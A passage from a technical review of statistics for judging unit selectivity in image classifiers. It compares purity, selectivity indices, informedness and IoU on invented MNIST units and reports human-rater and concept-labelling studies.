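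| Kullback-Leibler selectivity, cut at 0 | 1.32 bits | 0.10 bits | 0 bits |
| Kullback-Leibler selectivity, cut at 0.4 | 1.32 bits | 0.10 bits | 3.32 bits |
| Localist | no | no | yes, for 7 |
| Best informedness | 0.67 | 0.05 | 1 |

Each of the three units ranks first in at least one row of the table. Gale and colleagues also found such disagreements in trained networks, using photographs.

### Class diversity, purity and visible shapes

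A unit can have high class diversity and still respond to a single visual pattern. Unit A's images come from four digits, but they all contain a loop. People often take high class diversity as a sign that a unit is polysemantic, or responsive to unrelated patterns, which would be a mistake here. Suppose half of the 2s have a loop at the bottom. If Unit A fired on those too, it would be a more accurate loop detector but score worse on these measures. Its purity would fall from 0.25 to 0.22, its index would fall from 0.5 to 0.44, and its class entropy would rise from 2 to 2.28 bits.

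A polysemantic unit can have no class diversity. For example, a unit that fires only on 7s with a crossbar and 7s with a long hook at the top left responds to two separate patterns, but its purity is 1.

High purity is just as easy to misread as evidence of a nameable pattern. Unit B's purity would be 1 whether its five images all had a crossbar, came from one writer with a thick pen, or shared a few pixels that no one would notice. Jacquier and colleagues use purity as label-based support for the claim that their training method makes the latents of sparse autoencoders more monosemantic. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each latent gives the amount of one direction, and a monosemantic latent responds to a single concept. The purity results support the narrower claim that the latents became more closely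 tied to the image classes. On digits, a method that replaced loop detectors with detectors for single digits would also raise purity.

One can also avoid class labels altogether. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* is the origin of the MonoSemanticity score, which measures how alike a unit's activating images are. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses every image, weighted by activation, because units differ in how specialised they are and no fixed number of top images suits them all. In the version that Jacquier and colleagues give,

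$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{i<j} w_i w_j s_{ij}}{\sum_{i<j} w_i w_j},$$

where $w_i$ is the unit's activation on image $i$, rescaled so that its lowest activation becomes 0 and its highest 1. The similarity $s_{ij}$ between images $i$ and $j$ comes from a separate, already trained image encoder. Rescaling removes Unit C's constant 0.2, so its score is the average similarity between pairs of 7s. Unit B's score rests on the ten pairs among its five images. Unit A's depends on whether the encoder places a 0 near a 9, which an encoder trained on photographs may or may not do. The choice of encoder matters in practice. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) reports that the score depends strongly on it, and that some encoders inflate the score because their outputs for different images all point in similar directions.

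### Rarely active units and chance

A unit that fires on a single image has purity 1, class entropy 0 and a class selectivity index of 1, whatever the image shows. Gale and colleagues include this case in their generated data. The scores are still high by chance when a unit fires on two random images. Purity is 1 if both images show the same digit, which happens about one time in ten, and 0.5 otherwise. The expected purity is therefore $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.55$.

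When a unit fires with equal strength on all its activating images and the digits are equally common, its selectivity index is $(10p - 1)/(8p + 1)$, where $p$ is its purity. The table shows the expected values from this formula for units that fire on random images.

| Number of random images | Expected purity | Expected index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
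| 5 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| 60 | 0.17 | 0.28 |

So a unit that fires on ten random images has about the same expected index as Unit A, which follows loops perfectly. Interpreting either statistic requires knowing how many images activate the unit. Jacquier and colleagues' results show a related effect with real data. Their sparse autoencoders keep only the $k$ most active latents for each image, so raising $k$ from 32 to 128 makes the average latent fire on about four times as many images. For one image encoder, the mean purity of the unmodified version fell from 0.244 to 0.065.

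However, Unit B almost certainly responds to something that is more common in 7s, because five random images would all show the same digit only about once in 10,000 tries. Its informedness is only 0.05, so this feature is absent from nearly all 7s. A pure unit is also more likely to turn up by chance when a researcher searches many units. In a layer of 2,048 units that each fire on five random images, there is nearly a one-in-five chance that at least one has purity 1, and a researcher who shows only the purest unit would probably show that one.

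A null distribution describes the values a statistic would take if units had no real connection to classes. Knauer and Rodner (January 2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, derive one for their own selectivity measure. They start from the mutual information between each unit and each concept. For a given unit and concept, they rank all $N$ units and find the fraction $\hat{p}$ whose mutual information with the concept is at least as high as the given unit's. The unit's surprisal for that concept is $-\log \hat{p}$, which is large if few other units match it. Its selectivity for the concept is this surprisal divided by the sum of its surprisals for all $C$ concepts.

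If units and concepts have no special connection, $\hat{p}$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Surprisal then follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and one concept's share of the total follows a Beta(1, $C-1$) distribution. The probability of a share of at least $s$ by chance is

$$(1 - s)^{C-1}.$$

With ten digits, the probability that a unit has at least half of its total surprisal on a given digit by chance is $0.5^9$, or about 0.002. Knauer and Rodner take the smaller of this probability and the ranking probability $\hat{p}$, then multiply it by $2NC$ to allow for both tests on every pair of unit and concept. For a layer of 16 units and ten digits, the factor is 320, which raises 0.002 to about 0.6. The share would have to reach about 0.62 for the corrected value to fall below 0.05. The ranking alone can never give a corrected value that low, because $\hat{p}$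 is at least $1/N$, so its corrected value is at least $2C$, or 20 here.

Knauer and Rodner applied the test to TabPFN, a model for data in tables, with medical diagnoses as concepts. The most selective and salient pairs in four prediction tasks had selectivities of 0.73, 0.62, 0.53 and 0.30, and only the first two were statistically significant. Chance could easily have produced a selectivity as large as 0.53 in the third task.

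The test is less suited to digit networks. It assumes many units and independent scores, as Knauer and Rodner acknowledge, but a 16-unit layer gives $\hat{p}$ only 16 possible values. The ten digit labels also exclude one another, so a unit's scores for different digits can't be fully independent. And because the test ranks units against each other, every digit has a top-ranked unit, even if no unit scores well for it. A simpler method is to keep the activations fixed, shuffle the labels many times, and recompute the statistic each time. Shuffling doesn't change how many images a unit fires on, so the method accounts for units that rarely fire. It can show that a unit is related to the classes, but not that it is more closely related to them than a random direction in the same layer is.

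### Thresholds and the number of classes

The results for Unit C depend almost entirely on the threshold above which it counts as active. With a threshold of 0, its activity provides no information about the digit, but with a threshold of 0.4, it detects 7s perfectly. Amjad and colleagues use 0 for ReLU units, which is a natural choice, and 0.5 for sigmoid units, because sigmoid activations are always above 0. With a threshold of 0, every sigmoid unit would be active on every image and have a purity of 0.1 on balanced digits.

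In their experiments, using more than two bins made little difference to how units ranked, so units like C may be uncommon in ReLU layers. The number of bins did matter in one sigmoid network trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images. There, the rise in Kullback-Leibler selectivity from the first hidden layer to the second appeared with four or eight bins but not with two. Informedness avoids this problem by trying every threshold. But the network doesn't have to use the best threshold, so a high informedness doesn't mean that later layers separate the digit that way.

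The number of classes matters as much as the threshold. If a unit fires equally on all images of $k$ out of $C$ classes and on nothing else, its class selectivity index is

$$\frac{C - k}{C + k - 2}.$$

Unit A fires on four of the ten digits, so its index is 0.5. A unit that fires on four of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, would score 0.994. An index of 0.9 on digits is therefore a very different finding from the same index on photographs.

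Another index with the same name is even less suitable for digits. In *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017) take the $N$ images that excite a unit most and find the smallest number of classes, $M$, that accounts for a chosen share of the total activation. Their class selectivity index is $(N - M)/(N - 1)$. They use up to 100 images per unit, which on ImageNet could come from 100 different classes. With ten digits, $M$ is at most 10, so with 100 images even a unit with no preference would score at least 90/99, or about 0.91, and look highly selective.

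Purity moves in the opposite direction. A unit that fires on every image of one class and on a tenth of all other images has an informedness of 0.9 for any number of classes. With ten digits and 100 images each, it fires correctly on 100 images and wrongly on 90, for a purity of 0.53. With 1,000 classes of the same size, it fires wrongly on 9,990 images and its purity is 0.01. Gale and colleagues report some "false alarm rates" above 99% for units with high informedness, but these are shares of the images above the threshold. In the example with 1,000 classes, 99% of those images come from other classes, although the usual false alarm rate, the share of other-class images that the unit fires on, is 10%.

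### Averages over a layer

Papers often summarise a whole layer or network with one number. Leavitt and Morcos average the class selectivity index over the units of each layer and then over layers:

$$\mu_{SI} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \frac{1}{U_l} \sum_{u=1}^{U_l} SI_u,$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $U_l$ the number of units in layer $l$, and $SI_u$ the index of unit $u$. Averaging within layers first prevents layers with many units from dominating the result. Units that never fire count as 0 and lower this average, whereas Jacquier and colleagues leave them out of their average purity. A layer with five perfect single-digit detectors and five dead units has a mean index of 0.5 by the first method, the same as ten copies of Unit A.

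The average index can also be fairly high when no unit singles out some of the digits. Units A, B and C have a mean index of 0.67, but they don't distinguish between 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, since A and B give 0 for all of these digits and C gives 0.2. They don't distinguish between 0, 6, 8 and 9 either. A network using only these units could separate 7s, looped digits and the rest, so its accuracy on this test set would be at most 30%.

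Amjad and colleagues describe the same problem for Kullback-Leibler selectivity. If one class is particularly easy to recognise, it may produce the maximum for every unit in the layer, and the scores then give no information about the other classes. They suggest keeping all the divergences for each unit instead of only the largest. For digits, that again gives a table with one row per unit and one column per digit. The highest value in each column shows how well the best single unit separates that digit from the others.

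A layer can still contain the information needed to identify a digit when all the values in that digit's column are low. The network can identify the digit by elimination, like the pruned network that predicted 2 whenever the other nine outputs were low. The information can also be in a combination of units. Suppose two units each fire on half of the 4s and half of the 9s, with both or neither firing on each 4 and exactly one firing on each 9. Neither unit alone helps to tell the two digits apart, but together they do it without error. Every statistic calculated from one unit at a time misses this. Amjad and colleagues give the general form of the example.

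## Tests of the statistics against each other and against human judgement

Invented units show that the statistics can disagree, but not how often they do in a trained network. Gale and colleagues studied this in 2020 using AlexNet, which sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They computed several measures for the same units, then asked volunteers what they could recognise in images synthesised for the layers containing those units.

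### Several measures on the same units

Gale and colleagues ran about 1.3 million photographs through AlexNet and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. Leaving out the misclassified photographs probably makes the units look a little more selective than they are. They recorded activations for 233 units in conv5, the last convolutional layer, and for 2,738 units in fc6 and 2,239 in fc7, the two fully connected layers that follow.

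The layer fc7 looked highly selective by two of the measures. The class selectivity index was above 0.9 for 1,487 of its 2,239 units, and 14 units had a purity above 0.9 over their top 60 images. But no unit in any of the three layers was localist. The highest recall with perfect precision was only 0.08, for unit fc7.255, which seemed to detect Monarch butterflies. This unit had a purity of 0.97 and an index of 0.9, yet at least one photograph of something else activated it more strongly than 92% of the Monarch photographs did.

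The index and purity were also highest for different units. For each layer, the table shows the unit with the highest index and the unit with the highest purity, with purity calculated over the top 100 images.

| Unit | Selected for | Class selectivity index | Purity, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv5.78 | highest index | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| fc6.582 | highest index | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| fc7.31 | highest index | 0.94 | 0.11 |
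| conv5.0 | highest purity | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| fc6.1199 | highest purity | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| fc7.255 | highest purity | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Across units, the index and purity had a correlation of 0.38 with each other, but only 0.14 and 0.15 with the best informedness, so neither is a good substitute for it. Gale and colleagues also counted the classes among each unit's top 100 images as a simple measure of class diversity. This count had a correlation of −0.68 with purity, as expected since both summarise the same images, but only −0.22 with informedness.

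A unit can have a high index for more than one class. In fc7, the mean index was 0.848 for each unit's best class and 0.831 for its second-best. One unit scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common class among its top images was orangutans. Similarly, in a digit classifier, a unit that fires equally on all 4s and 9s and on nothing else has an index of 0.8 for both.

### A butterfly detector that misses butterflies

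Gale and colleagues used jitterplots to show what a single score leaves out. A jitterplot has one dot per image. The dot's horizontal position shows the unit's activation, and its height is arbitrary, to keep the dots from overlapping. For unit fc6.1199, 59 of the 60 dots farthest to the right are Monarchs. A 2015 criterion counts any unit with a purity above 0.75 as an object detector, so this one would qualify easily. But those 59 are only 5% of the 1,241 Monarchs in the data. The others are spread along the whole scale, with 72 at exactly zero.

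Lowering the threshold brings in more Monarchs and many more photographs of other things. Gale and colleagues report that when the threshold is set to give fc6.1199 its best informedness, 0.82, over 99% of the photographs above it don't show Monarchs. They report the same for the unit with the highest informedness of all, 0.91, but those two figures don't quite fit together. A unit with an informedness of 0.91 fires on at most 9% of the other photographs, or about 65,000. If it fired on that many and on every Monarch, about 98% of the photographs it fired on would not show Monarchs.

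Both percentages mostly reflect how rare any one class is among 1,000. These units miss most Monarchs when the threshold is set to exclude almost all other images, which is stronger evidence against calling them butterfly detectors.

Gale and colleagues conclude that purity and the class selectivity index give misleadingly high estimates, and that these networks don't learn object detectors in their hidden layers. They found similar problems in GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) and VGG-16, where Network Dissection, a method that compares activations with labelled regions of images, had identified bus detectors. For every such unit, at least 40 of the top 100 images didn't show buses.

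The conclusion about the statistics seems right. The conclusion about detectors depends partly on how "detector" is defined, as Gale and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that one might reasonably call a unit a detector if, at some threshold, it fires on most images of an object and on more images of that object than of anything else. They add that some units respond to unknown features that are more common in one class than in others.

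### What volunteers recognised

For the behavioural experiment, Gale and colleagues synthesised 100 images for each of 3,299 units from conv5, fc6 and the output layer, using a second network to keep the images realistic. Five or six volunteers saw each unit's 100 images as one panel and said whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. If so, they named it.

| Layer | "Yes" answers | Units with at least 80% "yes" | Name matched the class of the most activating photograph | Name matched the class with the highest index |
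|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 21.7% | 4.3% | 34.1% | 0% |
| fc6 | 21.0% | 3.1% | 23.3% | 18.9% |
| Output | 71.2% | 59.3% | 95.4% | 94.6% |

The last two columns cover only units with at least 80% "yes" answers. Conv5 had about 11 of these, so the percentages for that layer are rough. For one of these units, people saw dogs and the most activating photograph showed a retriever, but the class with the highest index was "monitor". The output layer is a useful check on the method because training ties each output to one class. People usually recognised that class, so the low rates in the hidden layers aren't simply due to poor images.

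Researchers who think hidden units detect parts or textures can reasonably reply that the experiment tests only for whole objects. A detector for orange and black wing patterns should fire on other insects with similar wings and miss Monarchs whose wings are hidden, so it would fail as a Monarch detector even if it detected the pattern perfectly. The volunteers couldn't have revealed this either, because they were trained to answer "no" to panels that shared only a colour, shape or texture. The reply doesn't show that any particular unit detects a part, which would require images labelled for that part.

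The distinction matters even more for digits, because the hypothesis that units detect strokes and loops is about shapes, which the volunteers' instructions excluded.

### Predicting which photograph excites a unit

Another kind of experiment tests whether people can predict a unit's response without having to name what it detects. Participants see images that excite the unit strongly and images that excite it weakly, then choose which of two new photographs excites it more. Guessing should give 50% accuracy. The task works for whole objects, parts, textures and patterns that have no name.

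Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran this task on InceptionV1, first with 10 participants and then with 23. In the first experiment, people chose correctly 92% of the time with natural photographs as examples and 82% with synthesised images. Without examples, they were close to chance. The photographs were meant only as a baseline, but people were also faster and more confident with them than with the synthesised images.

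In the second experiment, accuracy was 91% for photographs and 72% for synthesised images when participants saw nine strongly and nine weakly activating examples. With a single strongly activating example, it fell to 73% and 64% respectively. Experts did no better than lay participants. Units hand-picked for clear visualisations were only slightly easier than randomly chosen ones, and the difference wasn't significant.

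*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) adapted the task to test people's understanding of causes, by covering up either of two regions of a photograph and asking which version changed the unit's activation less. In over 12,000 trials with 323 crowd workers, synthesised images again helped, but no more than natural ones.

These accuracies are close to an upper limit because Borowski and colleagues chose the two new photographs from opposite extremes of the unit's activations. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) also points out that the test images were curated, not random. Someone could do well by learning what the top images look like without being able to predict the unit's response to a typical image.

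Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this on a larger scale, collecting over 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine networks, with 30 participants for each unit. With natural examples and extreme test photographs, participants were about 80% accurate for every network, and neither larger networks nor more training data improved their accuracy.

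They then made the task harder for two of the networks by taking the test photographs from the 99th percentile of activation rather than the top. Accuracy dropped sharply with natural examples and came close to chance with synthesised ones. Among the 10,000 MNIST test images, the 99th percentile is the hundredth-strongest image, which still activates the unit more than almost all the others. An interpretation based on the ten strongest images could fail well before the hundredth.

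Zimmermann and colleagues also looked for a simple statistic that would predict which units people understood. They expected units that fire rarely to be easier to understand, since they might respond to something more specific, but found no meaningful relation.

### Chance levels and newer tasks

The true chance level is higher than 50%. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the task but replaced the strongly activating examples with photographs from the middle of the unit's ranking, which reveal almost nothing about it. People still chose correctly in 60.0% of trials for one network and 53.6% for another. They could do this by elimination, since the weakly activating examples show what the unit doesn't respond to.

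Zimmermann and colleagues reported 83% for the first network and 80% for the second, but the order reverses when each network is measured from its own baseline. The first is then about 23 percentage points above chance and the second about 27. People still learned a lot from the strongly activating examples, but less than a comparison with 50% suggests.

Colin and colleagues then designed two tasks that participants cannot solve by eliminating a wrong answer. In one, participants click where they think a feature appears in a new photograph. In the other, they describe the feature in their own words. A click scores 0.5 at a location with average activation and 1 at the location with the highest activation. Descriptions get one score for how well they fit the activating image regions and another for how closely different people's descriptions agree.

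They applied both tasks to directions from sparse autoencoders in six vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. After quality checks, they analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. The most readable features came from a network trained on class labels, which had a median click score of 86 out of 100. DINOv2, which learned without labels, had the lowest click score, 71, and the least agreement between descriptions. Yet people were most confident when describing DINOv2's features. Someone's confidence that they see a loop in a unit's top images is therefore weak evidence that others would see one too.

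Human experiments are expensive, which limits how many units they can cover. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), participants took 25 minutes on average to interpret and score images for just two units. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that measures how similar two images look. For each test image $q$, the program computes

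$$\Delta(q) = s(q, E^+) - s(q, E^-),$$

where $E^+$ and $E^-$ are the strongly and weakly activating examples and $s$ is the average similarity between $q$ and a set of examples. It favours the test image with the larger $\Delta$. A unit's score is the average probability that the program assigns to the correct image over 20 trials.

The scores correlated at 0.80 with human accuracy on individual units. Noise in the human data would limit even a perfect predictor to about 0.82. In a test on new units, the program picked those it rated easiest and hardest in two networks. 236 people then found the units rated easiest easier than randomly chosen ones, and the units rated hardest harder.

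The program's success suggests that the task largely measures whether a unit's top images look alike. These experiments therefore need random directions as a control, just as inspecting top images does.

### Units shared between models

A unit is less likely to be an accident of one training run if several networks independently learn a similar one. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (June 2026), Dravid, Bahri and colleagues searched for such units in pairs of models. They ran the same inputs through both models and computed the correlation between every unit in one and every unit in the other. They counted two units as shared if each was the other's closest match.

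Larger models had more shared units, but these made up a smaller fraction of all units. The number of shared units grew roughly as the total number of units raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many units has only about four times as many shared ones. Untrained networks had very few matches and no such trend. DINOv3, a recent family of vision models, didn't follow the trend either.

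Dravid and colleagues explain the growth with a model of limited capacity. They assume that the most useful features have nearly dedicated units, while the rest share units in mixtures that differ from one network to the next. A larger network can have dedicated units for more features. The model therefore predicts that the units that recur across networks should become more selective with scale, while the others stay mixed.

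In a test of this on images, the language model GPT-5.4 received the 20 images that activated a unit most, with maps of where the unit was active, and judged whether one visual feature explained them all. In larger vision models, the share of "yes" answers was higher for shared units and lower for the rest. No people judged the units. In a separate check, GPT-5.4 saw a unit's top 20 images and had to identify which of ten new images would activate it. Its accuracy was 79%, while guessing would give 50%. Like the first human experiments, this was an easy version of the task, because half the new images ranked just below the top 20 and the other half came from the weaker half of the ranking.

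GPT-5.4 judged a smaller share of units to respond to a single feature as the number of images it saw rose from two to 50, though the gap between shared and other units remained. Ten similar digits are therefore weaker evidence of a single feature than 50 would be.

Dravid and colleagues warn that such verdicts also depend on how broad the categories are. A unit that responds to cats and dogs responds to one thing if the category is mammals and to two if the categories are species. They therefore use the judgements only to compare groups of units, not to decide what any one unit detects. Similarly, a unit that fires on 6s and 9s is polysemantic if the categories are digit classes or loop positions, but not if the category is "loop".

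### From photographs to digits

All these experiments used networks trained on photographs or text. We found no comparable study of a digit network with human raters, though one may exist. We therefore don't know how often people could predict the response of an MNIST unit, or whether they would agree on what it detects.

Some of the findings should also apply to digit classifiers because they concern the measures rather than the images. The top 60 images are about 6% of a digit's roughly 1,000 test images, close to the 5% in the Monarch example, so a digit unit with perfect purity could also miss most images of its digit. Jitterplots work equally well for digits, and with only ten classes, each digit can have its own colour.

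These percentages depend on the number of classes, so they won't apply to digit classifiers. AlexNet's low rate of recognisable objects also has no direct equivalent there, since ImageNet classes are mostly distinct objects, while digits are built from the same few strokes.

The prediction task would need changes before it could test whether units respond to strokes. If a unit's top images are all 9s and one of the two test images is a 9, people can pick the 9 without knowing whether the unit responds to the loop, the stem or the whole digit. Both test images should therefore show the same digit, such as a 2 with a loop and a 2 without one. The weakly activating examples are also a problem, because a ReLU unit may output exactly 0 for thousands of images, which would make the choice among them arbitrary.

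A click task could show whether people can locate what a unit responds to, but raters would need the option to answer that it responds to a position rather than a shape. In centred digits, a unit that responds to ink in one place could easily be mistaken for a stroke detector. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) has a category for features that respond to a fixed location whatever the image shows.

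Such a study would also need an untrained network as a control, because even random weights can produce similar-looking top images when there are only ten kinds of image to choose from. *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026) includes this control in an experiment where people match groups of strongly or weakly activating images. Matching units between separately trained digit networks would be useful, but shared units could still respond to something other than a stroke. For example, both networks could learn to use the ink near the bottom edge that helps to separate 1s from 7s after centring.

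## Matching units to labelled strokes, loops and curves

To test whether a unit responds to loops, researchers need images sorted by shape instead of by digit. They collect one set with loops and one without, run both through the network, and measure how well the unit's activation separates them. Informedness can measure this at a chosen threshold, with "contains a loop" in place of the digit class. Another common measure needs no threshold:

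$$A = P(a^+ > a^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(a^+ = a^-).$$

Here $a^+$ is the unit's activation on a random image with a loop, and $a^-$ is its activation on a random image without one. $A$ is 1 if every image with a loop activates the unit more than every image without one, and 0.5 if the unit doesn't separate the two sets at all. The second term counts each tie as half, and ties are common in ReLU units.

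The images without loops affect the result as much as those with loops. If most of the images without loops are 1s and 7s, which have little ink, a unit that responds to the total amount of ink will separate the two sets well.

### Overlap between activation maps and masks

A convolutional unit produces an activation map, a grid with one activation for each position. *Network Dissection* (2017) uses this map to check whether the unit fires where a concept appears. The check requires masks that mark each concept's pixels. These come from Broden, a collection of photographs with labels for objects, parts, materials, colours and other concepts.

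For each unit $k$, the method finds the threshold $T_k$ that only 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed, counting every position in every image. It enlarges each activation map to the size of the mask and marks the positions at or above $T_k$. If $M_k(x)$ is the marked area in image $x$ and $L_c(x)$ is the mask for concept $c$, the score is the intersection over union:

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}.$$

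The sums run over the whole dataset, so firing on images that lack the concept lowers a unit's score. According to *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* (2021), the unit then gets the label of its highest-scoring concept. A longer version of the original work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), counts the unit as a detector if that score exceeds 0.04.

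If the marked area and the mask are the same size, they need to share only about 8% of their pixels to reach this cut-off. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the value as surprisingly low and unexplained. *Network Dissection* partly addresses this by reporting that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not its qualitative results. That supports comparisons between networks, but it doesn't show that any particular unit above 0.04 deserves its label.

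The 0.5% threshold also limits how high a score can be. If a concept covers a share $q > 0.005$ of all pixels, its IoU can't exceed $0.005/q$. For example, if the strokes that form loops covered 5% of the pixels in a set of digits, a unit that marked only loops would score at most 0.1. No unit could reach 0.04 for a concept that covered more than 12.5% of the pixels.

Chance scores also differ for digits. Suppose ink covers a fifth of all pixels and a quarter of the ink is in loops. A unit that marked inked pixels at random would score about 0.023, more than half the cut-off. One that marked random ink only in 0s, 6s, 8s and 9s could score about 0.07, because most of the ink in those digits is in loops. Anyone applying the method to digits should therefore set a new cut-off using baselines like these.

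*Net2Vec* (2018) starts from each concept and finds the unit that best marks it. Every concept then has a best unit, even if no unit marks it well. *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* describes a search through logical combinations of concepts, such as "loop and not vertical line". These combinations add candidate labels, which makes a fairly high score more likely by chance.

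Of these methods, only separation scores work for units in fully connected layers, because those units have no activation map. Convolutional digit networks have maps, but these are coarse. In the network that Crabbé and van der Schaar trained on MNIST, the second convolutional layer has maps of 8 by 8 positions. When a map is enlarged to the size of the image, each position covers 3.5 pixels in each direction, roughly the width of a stroke.

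A unit can also score low because nobody labelled what it detects. *Network Dissection* warns of this in Broden, and the problem is more serious for digits, where the available sets label only a few shapes. None of them has a label for ink near the bottom edge, for instance. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) describes a later version of the method in which a second network draws the masks, but that network learned to recognise the contents of photographs.

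### Labelled concepts for digits

Crabbé and van der Schaar label whole MNIST digit classes with four concepts: loop, vertical line, horizontal line and curvature. For each concept, they draw 200 positive and 200 negative training images and fit a classifier to a layer's activations. They test it on 100 other images, half of them positive, and repeat the experiment ten times with new images.

The concept classifier can draw a curved boundary, so the region it assigns to a concept may consist of several clusters of activations. It was more accurate than a linear classifier, especially in later layers, and its accuracy rose with depth. All the MNIST concepts passed a permutation test, which refits the classifier on shuffled labels to see how well it does by chance.

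Crabbé and van der Schaar also calculated the share of each digit's test images that fall inside each concept's region. The correlation between these shares and the labels was 1.00. It was 0.60 for an older linear method, which measures how predictions change along a direction and which missed the curvature of the 2. These results are for all the units of a layer together, so a single unit may do much worse.

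Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, drew shapes instead of labelling digits. Their set contains 1,500 images each of lines, curves, circles, semicircles, right angles and crossings. A program draws each shape on a canvas of 112 by 112 pixels, varies its size and proportions, rotates it in steps of 20 degrees, shifts it by up to 5 pixels and shrinks the result to 28 by 28. The labels are nested, so a circle also counts as a semicircle and a curve, and a crossing also counts as a right angle and a line.

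For each shape, they fitted linear classifiers to up to three layers in each of five kinds of digit network. The table gives the average F1 score, which combines recall with precision (of the images classified as containing the shape, the share that do). The last row gives each network's F1 score on the digits themselves.

| Concept | LeNet-5 | M3 | ResNet-8 | Vision transformer | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
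| Circle | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| Semicircle | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Curve | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Crossing | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.91 |
| Right angle | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| Line | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Digits | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

LeNet-5 and ResNet-8 classify digits about equally well, but crossings are much easier to recover from ResNet-8's activations. Evidently, a network can classify digits well even when crossings are not easy to recover from its activations. VGG-16 has the highest scores, but it had already been trained on photographs, so it may not have learned its shape information from digits.

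Scores for different shapes aren't directly comparable, because some shapes are more common than others. Under the nested labels, half the drawn images contain a line but only a sixth contain a crossing. On a test set made up only of drawn shapes, a classifier that always answered "yes" would have an F1 score of 0.67 for lines and 0.29 for crossings, so LeNet-5's 0.82 for lines is less impressive than it looks. The scores are also for weighted combinations of units, so a fair comparison would fit the same classifiers to raw pixels and to an untrained network.

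A program can find holes in real digits without any human labels. De Mijolla, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Interpretable Model Explainability on High-Dimensional Data*, count an MNIST image as having a hole if its black background pixels don't all connect. Their account of which digits have holes agrees with Kališnik's counts, except that they report almost no 3s with a hole. A thick stroke can fill in a hole, and the researcher has to decide how dark a grey pixel must be to count as background.

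*Morpho-MNIST* (2018) measures each digit's stroke length, stroke thickness, width, height and slant. *LeapFactual* (2025) explains that the Morpho-MNIST program converts the image to pure black and white and reduces the strokes to a thin skeleton. Stroke length is the length of the skeleton, thickness comes from the average distance between the skeleton and the nearest edge of the ink, and slant is a horizontal shearing angle. A researcher can correlate these numbers with a unit's activation, or use them to check that a supposed loop detector isn't responding to thick strokes.

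### A whole-digit unit can pass as a loop detector

Researchers have interpreted the same evidence from digit networks differently, as showing either parts of digits or whole digits. Erhan and colleagues thought the synthesised patterns for their third-layer units often resembled parts of digits, whereas Feucht and Bau describe that work as finding units for lines and curves in early layers and units for whole digits in late ones. Labelled concepts should help settle such questions, but not if the labels come from the digit classes.

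Unit A, one of the invented units used earlier to compare statistics, fires on every 0, 6, 8 and 9 and nothing else. It behaves like a loop detector, but it could just as well be responding to four whole digits and ignoring loops. Unit D is a true loop detector that fires on every image with a closed loop. In this example, the test set has 100 images of each digit, and closed loops appear in every 0, 6, 8 and 9, half of the 2s, half of the 4s, and no other image. The table shows the informedness of both units under different labels.

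| Images labelled as loops | Compared with | Unit A | Unit D |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0s, 6s, 8s and 9s | All other digits | 1 | 0.83 |
| All 0s, 2s, 6s, 8s and 9s | All other digits | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| All images with a hole | All images without one | 0.8 | 1 |
| Looped 2s | Plain 2s | 0 | 1 |
| Closed 4s | Open 4s | 0 | 1 |

When every 0, 6, 8 and 9 is labelled as having a loop, and no other digit is, Unit A scores perfectly even though it ignores loops. The true loop detector scores worse because it also fires on looped 2s and closed 4s. The two units score the same on Crabbé and van der Schaar's loop labels, which include the 2. Unit A still scores 0.8 when every image is labelled correctly, since most images with a hole come from those four digits. Only comparisons between images of the same digit clearly distinguish the units.

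The same problem affects the correlation of 1.00 between regions and labels. The layer behind that result has only five units, and the network computes all ten digit outputs from their activations. If the network is accurate, those activations therefore identify the digit, and the digit determines the loop label. The curved boundary makes this easier, because a "loop" region can consist of one cluster for each of the five digits. The rise in accuracy with depth also fits this explanation, since digit classes usually become easier to separate in later layers.

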